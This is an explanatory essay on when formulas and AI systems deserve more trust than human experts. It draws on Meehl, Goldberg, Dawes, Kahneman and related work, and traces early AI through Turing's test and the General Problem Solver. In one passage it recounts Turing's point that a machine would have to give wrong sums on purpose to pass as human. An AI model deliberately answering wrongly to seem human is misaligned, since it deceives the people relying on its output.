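# When machine judgement deserves more trust than human judgement in consequential decisions

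## What is compared when a machine's judgement is set against a person's

Since the 1950s, psychologists, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists have argued over when a formula or a computer program deserves more trust than a human expert. Judgement here means reaching a conclusion about a case from incomplete evidence, whether by a person or a program. The argument matters most for consequential decisions, in which errors do serious or irreversible harm, such as choosing a course of treatment, detaining someone or using force.

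Four kinds of machine have entered the debate, roughly in this order. A statistical formula combines a handful of recorded facts by a fixed rule, so the same data always give the same answer. Such formulas have matched or beaten experts in most published comparisons since 1954. An expert system reasons within a narrow field from knowledge that specialists helped to write down. A learned model takes its rule from past cases, such as thousands of labelled X-rays, rather than from a programmer. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task without being built for a particular one. Some of these models work as agents, which choose and carry out actions as well as answering questions.

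### Predicting, weighing and acting

A bank that receives a credit-card payment has to estimate how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. It also has to settle how much worse it is to let a thief's payment through than to turn away an honest customer, and then approve or refuse the payment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, use this example to separate the prediction, the weighing of outcomes and the action, which people ordinarily group together as "deciding".

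Their model is the standard one for choice under uncertainty, with one change. The decision-maker picks an action x from a set X without knowing the true state of the world, θ (fraud or no fraud). A prediction is a signal s that shifts the probabilities of the states to a new distribution, F(θ | s). The payoff from taking action x in state θ is u(x, θ). The best action is the one with the highest average payoff, each state counting in proportion to its probability:

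max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Textbook decision theory treats the payoffs, u, as known, but in the three economists' model somebody has to work out each payoff, which takes time and effort. The economists call this work "judgment", a much narrower use of the word than usual. A better fraud detector improves F but does not change u.

The same gap exists in medicine. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a scan report giving a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. A doctor can't decide whether to operate from those figures alone, because the decision also depends on the value of an invasive examination, and of doing nothing, in each of the three states. The economists assume that only people can judge those values. The distinction between predicting outcomes and valuing them holds without that assumption,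 since a general-purpose model's treatment recommendation reflects some weighting of outcomes, wherever the weighting came from.

Accurate predictions can make decisions worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because the side effects are hard on them. It decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts six-month survival well from how fast the tumour is growing, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. Those patients die even sooner, and when the hospital checks the model afterwards, the model separates long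 survivors from short ones at least as well as before.

The problem in that case is that the hospital asked the model to predict how long each patient would live, when the decision depended on how much longer each would live with the treatment than without it. The case is invented, though its medical assumptions are realistic, and the mathematical result behind it covers a simplified setting in which doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. Even so, it shows that a machine can make the better predictions and still be a bad guide to action.

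### Trust, reliance and the machine's role

Trust differs from reliance, and only reliance is visible. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using the machine's output. The two usually rise and fall together, but an operator who trusts a system may have no time to switch it on, and a clerk who distrusts a program may have to use it anyway.

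People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit. Asking people how much they trust a machine does not show which mistake they are making. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured behaviour by counting how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. Twenty of the 22 studied novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced doctors or judges.

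Someone who takes a machine's advice cannot know at the time whether it is right, so "follow it when it is correct" is not a usable standard. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the machine when the two disagree. It leaves out cases of agreement because the choice between them makes no difference there. The right level of reliance is the level a perfectly rational person with the same information would choose, and mistakes are measured by the payoff they lose. If the person and the machine are equally useless, any level of reliance does as well as any other.

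In practice, the question of trust is whose conclusion should prevail when the machine and the person disagree. Often the person receiving a conclusion can only defer to it, which means adopting it because of its source without checking the reasons.

How much it matters whether the machine or the person judges better depends on the machine's role. It may advise a person who decides, make decisions that take effect unless a person overrides them in a particular case, or decide alone. Engineers have used finer scales for decades; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator gets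 advice and assistance, while an observer watches a machine that decides alone. The approver level is a mixture, since the agent proceeds by itself in ordinary cases but needs consent in specified risky ones.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. So a finding that a machine predicts better than a doctor does not by itself determine which role the machine should have. Such a comparison is most directly relevant to a machine that decides alone. In the other two roles, the result for the patient depends on the machine and doctor together, so their joint performance needs to be tested separately.

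### Four quantities

Most comparisons researchers have run involve yes-or-no judgements, such as whether someone is ill or will reoffend. Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a person or machine makes these judgements. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that are judged positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that are judged negative.

Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, work through real counts from 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. A man tested positive if the level of a blood marker divided by the size of his prostate was 0.08 or above. Of 499 men with significant cancer, 489 tested positive, a sensitivity of 98%. Of 1,663 men without it, only 263 tested negative, a specificity of 16%. Raising the cutoff to 0.15 increases specificity to 57% and reduces sensitivity to 72%, although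 the test itself is unchanged. A single pair of figures therefore describes a judge's performance at one cutoff, and a machine that outputs a score can usually be used at many.

The base rate is the share of positive cases among all the cases that come before the judge. It was 23% among these men, and 26% of those who tested positive had significant cancer. In a population where the disease is rarer, the same test with the same sensitivity and specificity would yield a smaller share of correct alarms. (Sensitivity and specificity can themselves drift somewhat from one population to another, but the textbook treatment holds them fixed.)

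A judge that gives probabilities is well calibrated when those probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk should turn out to have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a test of two British formulas for predicting heart disease on 2 million patients. Both ranked a patient who went on to have heart disease above one who did not about 77% of the time, but one formula consistently overestimated risk. At the usual risk threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated formula would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while the other would select 206.

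Calibration can also fail when a model is used in a new setting. A model built in a university hospital, where the disease is common, may overstate risk in a regional hospital, where it is rarer. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and the cases it is later applied to.

### A worked comparison

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 50 of them are ill, a base rate of 5%. A doctor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, while a machine has 90% for both.

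| | Doctor | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found (of 50) | 40 | 45 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms, on average (of 950 healthy) | 47.5 | 95 |
| All errors | 57.5 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 46% | 32% |

The doctor makes fewer errors than the machine, with 94% of calls correct against 90%. But counting errors this way treats a missed illness as no worse than a needless follow-up. Let M be the harm of one miss and A the harm of one false alarm. Per 1,000 cases, the doctor's expected loss is 10M + 47.5A, and the machine's is 5M + 95A. The machine's is smaller when 5M is greater than 47.5A, that is, when a miss is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

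The break-even figure is the specificity given up divided by the sensitivity gained, multiplied by the number of healthy patients for each ill one: (0.05 / 0.10) × (950 / 50) = 9.5.

People seldom say outright how much worse a missed illness is than an unnecessary treatment, but they reveal it when they say how likely an illness would have to be before they acted on it. A patient who would accept treatment at a 5% risk but not below counts a missed illness as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because at that threshold there are 19 healthy people for each ill one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that when researchers asked clinicians from several countries how likely ovarian cancer must be to justify advanced surgery, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. Those thresholds imply that a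 miss is between 19 and 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

In the invented clinic, expected losses can be measured in units of one false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the doctor's expected loss is 237.5 and the machine's is 190, so the machine is the better choice. If a miss is as bad as 1.5 false alarms, the doctor is the better choice, with an expected loss of 62.5 against the machine's 102.5. At 9, which corresponds to the 10% threshold often recommended for that surgery, the doctor is only slightly better, at 137.5 against 140. Clinicians who agreed on every fact about the doctor and the machine could still disagree about which to use if they weighed misses differently, and more data on accuracy would not resolve that disagreement.

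Whether the machine does better than the doctor depends just as much on the base rate. In a screening programme where 10 people in 1,000 are ill, the same machine does better than the same doctor only if a miss is more than 49.5 times as bad as a false alarm. On a specialist ward where 200 in 1,000 are ill, a miss only has to be more than twice as bad.

The choice also depends on who else could judge. A specialist with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 95% would do better than this machine however much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A policy that needs no judge might also do better. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare tests with treating everybody and treating nobody, and find that treating everybody can be sensible when the disease is deadly and the cure mild. In the clinic above, treating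 everybody misses no one and raises 950 false alarms, and it does less harm than the machine once a miss is more than 171 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 1.2 times as bad, treating nobody does less harm than following the doctor.

The totals also don't show whether the machine's 5 missed patients are among the doctor's 10. If they are different people, someone who could tell which judge to follow in each case would do better than either judge alone. Guo and colleagues treat the best possible combination of the two as the upper limit for any partnership, and the better judge alone as the baseline it has to beat.

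The claim that the machine deserves more trust than the doctor therefore cannot be checked until someone specifies the class of cases, the alternative judge and the harm done by each kind of error. For this clinic, the full claim would be that, among patients of whom 5% are ill, following the machine does less harm than following this doctor, provided that a miss is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

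## Statistical formulas against expert judgement, 1954 to 2021

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared the accuracy of two ways to predict how a person will behave or respond to treatment. Clinics, parole boards and admissions offices make such predictions every day from a file of facts about the person. An expert can read the file and form an impression, which Meehl called clinical prediction, whatever the expert's profession. Or a clerk can apply a fixed rule to the same facts, such as a weighted sum or a table of past frequencies, which is mechanical prediction.

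Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, argue that using both a formula and expert judgement doesn't settle what to do when the two disagree. They were answering the many psychologists who thought it needless to compare the methods because a sensible clinician uses both. In their example, an equation predicts that a dental school applicant will do well, while the dean's committee, reading the same file, predicts that he will do badly. The school can't both admit and reject him, so it needs to know which prediction to act on.

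### Conditions for a fair comparison

Meehl's question is about how to combine facts of any kind. A formula can use an expert's impressions as easily as test scores, once someone records them in a form a clerk can count. In 1941 Wittman scored schizophrenic patients on 30 items before they had electroshock therapy. Some items were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, while others were psychoanalytic impressions of the patient's character. Wittman chose the weights by judgement. According to the figures Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of 343 patients, and the hospital's psychiatrists for about 45%.

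A fair test requires both sides to judge the same cases. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 background factors were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. But they also left many cases undecided, and being able to skip hard cases is an advantage.

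The formula and the expert also need the same data. If the formula had facts that the expert never saw, its success would not show that it combined facts better. It matters less if the expert has more data, because a formula that still does as well has done so at a disadvantage. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only a student's aptitude score and high-school record. The counsellors had both of those, as well as personality scores, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

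Finally, researchers have to test the formula on fresh cases, because the weights are chosen to work best on the cases at hand and some of that success is luck. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example in which researchers used ten measures to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois. Accuracy here is a correlation, which is 0 when predictions and outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they line up perfectly. The best-fitting weights reached 0.69 on the students used to fit them but only 0.57 on students held back for testing, and the lower figure is the one to compare with a human judge's accuracy.

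Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one, and that exception turned out to result from a statistical error.

### Goldberg's 861 profiles

Lewis Goldberg published such a comparison in 1965. It used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that gives each patient a profile of 11 scores. Goldberg collected 861 profiles of psychiatric patients. Hospital staff had diagnosed each patient as neurotic or psychotic, using much more information than the questionnaire. He asked 29 clinical psychologists, some in training and some experienced, to judge from the profile alone which diagnosis each patient had received.

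The psychologists were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. Goldberg's rule was right 70% of the time. It adds three of the scores, subtracts two others, and calls the patient psychotic if the result is 45 or more. (The "correct" answers were themselves human diagnoses, so some of the remaining errors may belong to the hospitals.)

The rule's lead of three points over the best psychologist is modest, but nobody could have known beforehand who the best would be. Goldberg's attempts to help the judges were more telling. He had them practise on further profiles and gave them the correct diagnosis immediately after each answer. After 4,000 practice judgements, none was as accurate as the rule. He also gave judges the rule's answer for each profile and let them ignore it. Their accuracy improved, but it would have been higher still if they had followed the rule every time.

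Leli and Filskov found the same pattern in 1984, when they asked clinicians to detect progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A rule built on one set of patients correctly classified 83% of a new set. Inexperienced clinicians correctly classified 63%, and experienced ones 58%. When shown the rule's answer, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%.

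In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died. They rated a series of features in each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of how severe the disease was. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, and some pointed slightly the wrong way. But when Einhorn put the doctors' ratings of the separate features into a formula, the formula did predict survival. The doctors had seen the relevant signs but lost the information while combining them, so a formula could improve on their overall ratings but still needed their ratings of the separate features.

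### What 136 studies add up to

Grove and Meehl gathered 136 studies of human behaviour and health, from diagnosis and parole to business failures and football results. They counted a difference in accuracy only if it was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less.

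*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full analysis, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Depending on how the studies were counted, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of them and the experts in 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made no difference to the result, but they did worse relative to the formulas when the data included a clinical interview.

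*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners, in 67 studies spanning 56 years. In the most rigorous set of 48 comparisons, formulas were 13% more accurate than the practitioners, an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual standards of psychology. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting and the type of formula.

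So the evidence that formulas seldom do worse than experts is much stronger than the evidence that they usually do better. The two tied in nearly half of the 136 studies, and in a tie the better choice depends on cost. Meehl calculated that a decision made by case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as one made by a supervised clerk applying a formula. But formulas aren't always cheaper. In 1996 a commercial computer report on one personality profile cost about $30, and most clinicians could interpret the profile in 10 to 40 minutes for less.

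Grove and Meehl found no field or profession common to the eight studies in which experts did better than the formulas. They attributed those results to chance and to the experts' extra information. That is plausible, but eight scattered studies would also be unlikely to reveal a narrow speciality in which experts really are better.

### Why the formulas win

An equation from the 1960s splits a judge's accuracy into three parts. Psychologists call it the lens model equation, because it treats the recorded facts as a lens through which the judge sees the outcome. Leaving out a residual term, it is:

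accuracy = G × Re × Rs

Re is the predictability of the outcome, measured as the correlation between the best possible weighted sum of the facts and what happens. Rs is the judge's consistency. A researcher measures it by finding the weighted sum that best reproduces the judge's conclusions and checking how closely those conclusions follow it. G is the match between the judge's weights and the best weights, measured as the correlation between the two sums.

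Suppose a judge has nearly the right weights (G = 0.9), the outcome is moderately predictable (Re = 0.6) and the judge is fairly consistent (Rs = 0.7). The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. A formula that copies the judge's weights is perfectly consistent (Rs = 1), so its accuracy is 0.54. The best formula would reach 0.60. The judge falls short of that by 0.22, of which 0.16 comes from inconsistency and only 0.06 from wrong weights.

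The prediction that a formula copying a judge should beat the judge has held up well. In 1970 Goldberg built a formula for each of his 29 psychologists from that psychologist's answers, without using the true diagnoses. By Dawes's count, 26 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologists they imitated. The gains were small, with an average correlation with the true diagnoses of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. Grove and Meehl report that the effect has appeared in 15 studies of various tasks.

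One study seemed to show that experts could beat formulas built to copy their judgements. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas that copied them classified 72% correctly. A few extreme values had distorted the ratios, so Goldberg rescaled them and reanalysed the data. In this reanalysis, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they copied. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly and beat 31 of the 43 officers.

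The residual term in the lens equation covers anything a judge gets right that no weighted sum can express, such as a telling combination of symptoms. A weighted-sum copy of the judge loses both this skill and the judge's inconsistency. Since the copies are usually more accurate than the judges, the skill must usually add less accuracy than the inconsistency takes away.

### How inconsistent experts are

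In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected measurements of unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, which they call noise. At one insurance company, underwriters who independently priced the same five customers typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as most of them and their managers had expected. Two psychiatrists who separately diagnosed 426 hospital patients agreed on the illness only half the time. When researchers gave 208 criminal judges 16 invented cases, the judges were unanimous about imprisonment in only three. In one case the average recommendation was 1.1 years in prison, but one judge recommended 15 years.

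These figures measure disagreement between people, whereas Rs in the lens equation measures how consistently one person follows a single policy. A formula removes both kinds of variation because it applies the same rule to every case. An organisation can measure noise by giving several employees the same file, even if it doesn't know the right answer.

The average squared error of a set of judgements is the square of their bias plus the square of their noise. If a group of valuers is 3 units too high on average (the bias) and their estimates scatter around that average by 4 units (the noise), the error is 9 + 16 = 25. A formula with the same bias would eliminate the noise and reduce the error to 9. Averaging the estimates of four valuers who judge independently would cut the squared noise to a quarter, reducing the error to 13. A formula with a large bias could do worse than this panel, and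 it would make the same mistake in every case.

### Equal weights

If experts do worse than formulas mainly because they are inconsistent, the exact weights in a formula should hardly matter. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this in 1974 by drawing 10,000 random sets of weights for each task. They fixed only the direction of each fact, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting every fact equally, after putting all the facts on a common scale. The table shows four of the comparisons Dawes reports, as correlations with the true outcome.

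| What was predicted | Average judge | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by fellow students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings of Oregon students, by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

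Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better. The judges therefore contributed knowledge of which facts mattered and in which direction, and little beyond that. (The admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale.)

Equal weights work because facts that all point the same way support each other, while their separate errors partly cancel. For m facts on a common scale, the correlation between their plain sum and the outcome is

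(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / √(m + m(m − 1)c)

where r₁ to rₘ are the correlations of the single facts with the outcome and c is their average correlation with each other. Four facts that each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with each other give 1.2 / √6.4, or 0.47. Changing the weights moderately does little harm. If two facts are unrelated to each other, a sum that counts the first one double still correlates 0.80 with a sum that counts the second one double.

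Fitted weights sometimes do better than equal weights. In the psychiatric data, fitted weights reached 0.46 and equal weights 0.34. Dawes recommends fitted weights when there are at least 15 or 20 past cases for each fact in the formula, and equal weights when there are fewer. Grove and Meehl likewise found that fitted weights gave the best results across their 136 studies.

A plain sum can predict better than people do even when it can't represent the true pattern. Experts sometimes object to such formulas on the grounds that they see patterns a sum would miss, and Yntema and Torgerson tested this in an artificial setting in 1961. They gave each of a series of ellipses a value that depended on its size, shape and greyness multiplied together in pairs, and told people the true value after every guess. People's guesses eventually correlated 0.84 with the true values, while an equally weighted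 sum of the three features correlated 0.97.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the most famous objection to formulas. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Anyone who learned that he had broken his leg a few days earlier and was in a hip cast would set the equation aside. No formula can list every such fact, and although each is rare, together they may affect many people.

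Grove and Meehl reply that when an expert and a formula agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases in which they disagree. If experts were usually right when they departed from the formula, they would beat it overall. They don't, so most of what they take for broken legs must not be good reasons to override the formula.

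The argument is valid, but it proves less than they suggest. In a tied study, the experts were right in about half of their disagreements with the formula, so their departures from it were harmless on average. The argument also doesn't apply to a study such as Goldberg's, in which the judges saw only the scores and couldn't have spotted a broken leg. Grove and Meehl see a further gap in it. Experts may depart from a formula because they have noticed something special or because they weigh the ordinary facts inconsistently. In the total, a larger number of bad departures could hide the good ones that came from noticing something special.

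In an invented example, a formula gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, and an expert disagrees with it in 200. Twenty of those are true broken-leg cases, and the expert is right in 18 of them. The other 180 disagreements come from the expert's ordinary inconsistency, and the expert is right in 72 of them. Overall, the expert gets 680 cases right, 20 fewer than the formula. Someone who followed the formula except in the 20 broken-leg cases would get 716 right, more than either the formula or the expert.

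So the practical advice is to override the formula rarely and only on strong evidence. The broken leg justifies an override because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast stays at home. A parole officer's sense that a prisoner has changed meets neither standard. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether experts could learn to limit their overrides to clear cases. Researchers have since measured what happens when judges and doctors override AI systems.

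Exceptions can also be unfair to the people they displace. Dawes points out that when a university admits a student with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away a student with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

### Theory, individuals and values

Another defence of experts is that they understand the person and can reason from causes, as an astronomer does when predicting an eclipse. Grove and Meehl accept that this can work if the expert has a nearly complete theory, access to the facts it requires and instruments that measure them accurately. In their view, no social science has any of the three. A formula doesn't need them, because all the unknown influences are already reflected in the record of past cases as a weaker correlation between the predictors and the outcome.

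Some clinicians object that statistics describe groups and can't apply to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette, who can choose a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded or one with five loaded. The odds matter even though the prisoner will pull the trigger only once. But every person belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency, and statistics alone doesn't settle how narrow the group should be. A 75-year-old man's chance of dying within the year changes when an insurer learns that he has a damaged heart valve, and again when it learns that he walks five miles a day. Narrower groups fit him better but contain fewer people, and ten yes-or-no facts already divide people into 1,024 groups.

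A formula may also work less well outside the place or time it was developed for. Grove and Meehl think that a formula that far outperformed clinicians elsewhere would probably keep some of its lead in a new clinic, and that a clerk could check this by counting hits and misses. They add that clinicians' habits also go out of date. Their view is reasonable, but they were guessing how much of the lead would remain, since they knew of no general evidence on how quickly formulas deteriorate.

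Values raise a more serious problem. Remus and Jenicke complained in 1978 that correlations don't reflect the different harms of different mistakes, such as calling a neurotic patient psychotic or the reverse. Dawes answered that most social choices involve picking the best few from a list, for which a good ranking is enough. That is true for a university with a fixed number of places, but not for a diagnosis, where someone has to decide how much risk justifies treatment. As the invented clinic in the previous section showed, a judge who makes more errors can still do less harm. In the few direct comparisons of diagnostic rules with doctors' judgement, the rules have rarely been superior. Usually one missed fewer illnesses and the other raised fewer false alarms, probably because they used different thresholds for a positive diagnosis.

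A formula can take account of values if someone states them. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that would stop an attacker more reliably. Civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries, and both sides hired ballistics experts to argue for particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet. They wanted stopping power, a low risk of serious injury and a low risk to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman then asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those three scales, without asking which bullet was best. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the psychologists weighted the scales equally. The bullet that scored highest had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and the city council and all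 the other parties accepted it.

The equal weights were still a choice of values. The two risk scales were almost identical, so avoiding harm effectively counted twice as much as stopping power. The formula made that choice visible, and a council that disliked it could have changed it.

### When an expert's intuition earns trust

Meanwhile, other psychologists were studying experts who were very good. One of them, Gary Klein, had spent his career studying firefighters and other skilled professionals. He worked with Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of intuition. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn its regularities.

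Klein's fire commanders seem to satisfy both conditions. They rarely compared options. They used more than ten years of experience to recognise the type of fire, thought of one plan, ran through it in their heads and carried it out if they found no flaw. Fires obey physical laws, and a commander soon finds out whether a plan has worked. In *Expertise*, Collins contrasts chess and poker, where the cues are reliable, with the stock market, where prices should already reflect public information. Poker shows that an environment can be regular without being certain, since good play wins money over many hands even though any single hand may lose. Feedback matters as much as regularity, and Larrick and Feiler specify in *Expertise in Decision Making* that it has to be immediate and accurate.

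An expert's confidence does not make a judgement reliable when these conditions are missing. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt certain again when he assessed the next candidate.

Goldberg's study fits this account, even though his judges had immediate, accurate feedback on thousands of profiles. They still didn't catch up with the rule, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation. The environment was the problem, because the cues in the profiles were weak. Even the best-fitting weights reached a correlation of only 0.46. People find it hard to learn weak cues and harder still to apply them consistently, while a formula applies them the same way every time.

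People can easily assume that a profession meets the conditions without checking. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, use the conditions to argue for building automated evaluators of AI systems from experts' reasoning. They suggest that medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning all "arguably" contain tasks that qualify, but one kind of diagnosis, psychiatric diagnosis from test profiles, did not meet the conditions. They tested their evaluators on news reporting by measuring how often the evaluators agreed with experts. Agreement can show that a program has captured what experts think, as it did with Goldberg's copies, but finding out whether the experts are right requires comparing their judgements with outcomes.

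Even an expert who meets the conditions may not beat a formula, because a formula can also learn reliable cues once somebody has recorded them. Experts have the clearest advantage when they use cues that nobody has written down yet. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some of these signs had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a formula built from the textbooks of the time would have missed them. The researchers then used the list to train new nurses.

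## The aim of general machine intelligence and the first case against using it, 1950 to 1976

While psychologists were comparing formulas with clinicians, a separate group of researchers, the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), wanted a machine that could do everything a clinician's mind does, including noticing the broken leg. A parole formula was meant only to predict how people would behave on parole. The AI researchers hoped that one kind of program would eventually make such predictions, diagnose illnesses and plan journeys.

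The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An observer exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human, and tries to tell which is which. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, calls the test one-sided because a machine that passes should count as intelligent, but an intelligent machine could fail because it knew too little about people.

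A machine can also pass for a person while giving wrong answers. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the observer asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and after half a minute gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing explains later in the article that a machine would have to make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. A machine that always added correctly would fail the test but be more useful to anyone who needed the correct total.

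In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to bring ten researchers to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for two months. Their proposal gave the field its name, artificial intelligence. It rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

Three goals have coexisted in the field ever since: to understand intelligence, to match human ability in general, and to build useful tools for limited tasks. A program that succeeds at one can fail at another. Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes programs that simulate human problem solving from "performance programs", which solve hard problems by any method that works. A faithful simulation of a psychiatrist would reproduce the psychiatrist's mistakes,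 whereas a diagnostic tool should avoid them. Chess programs eventually reached grandmaster level by examining enormous numbers of positions. McCarthy thought this taught researchers little about intelligence, and compared the work to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues proposed the General Problem Solver in 1957. It was the first serious attempt at a program whose method did not depend on the subject. The method, means-ends analysis, has four steps:

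1. Compare the present state with the goal and find a difference.
2. Look up an operation that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the present state doesn't allow the operation, make it a new goal to reach a state that does.
4. Carry out the operation and start again.

Newell and Simon illustrated the idea with a father taking his son to nursery school. The difference between where the boy is and where he should be is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes the new goal. A repair shop has batteries, so the father has to reach the shop, and so on.

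The program worked on strings of symbols. For example, it might have to use the rules of logic to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

| Present expression | Difference from the goal | Rule that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | R is on the wrong side | "A and B" can become "B and A" |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | The left part has "if" where the goal has "or" | "If not A, then B" can become "A or B" |
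| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | "A or B" can become "B or A" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

The programmer supplies the rules and a list matching them to differences, but doesn't need to know the solution. Given other rules and another list, the same program can work on a different puzzle.

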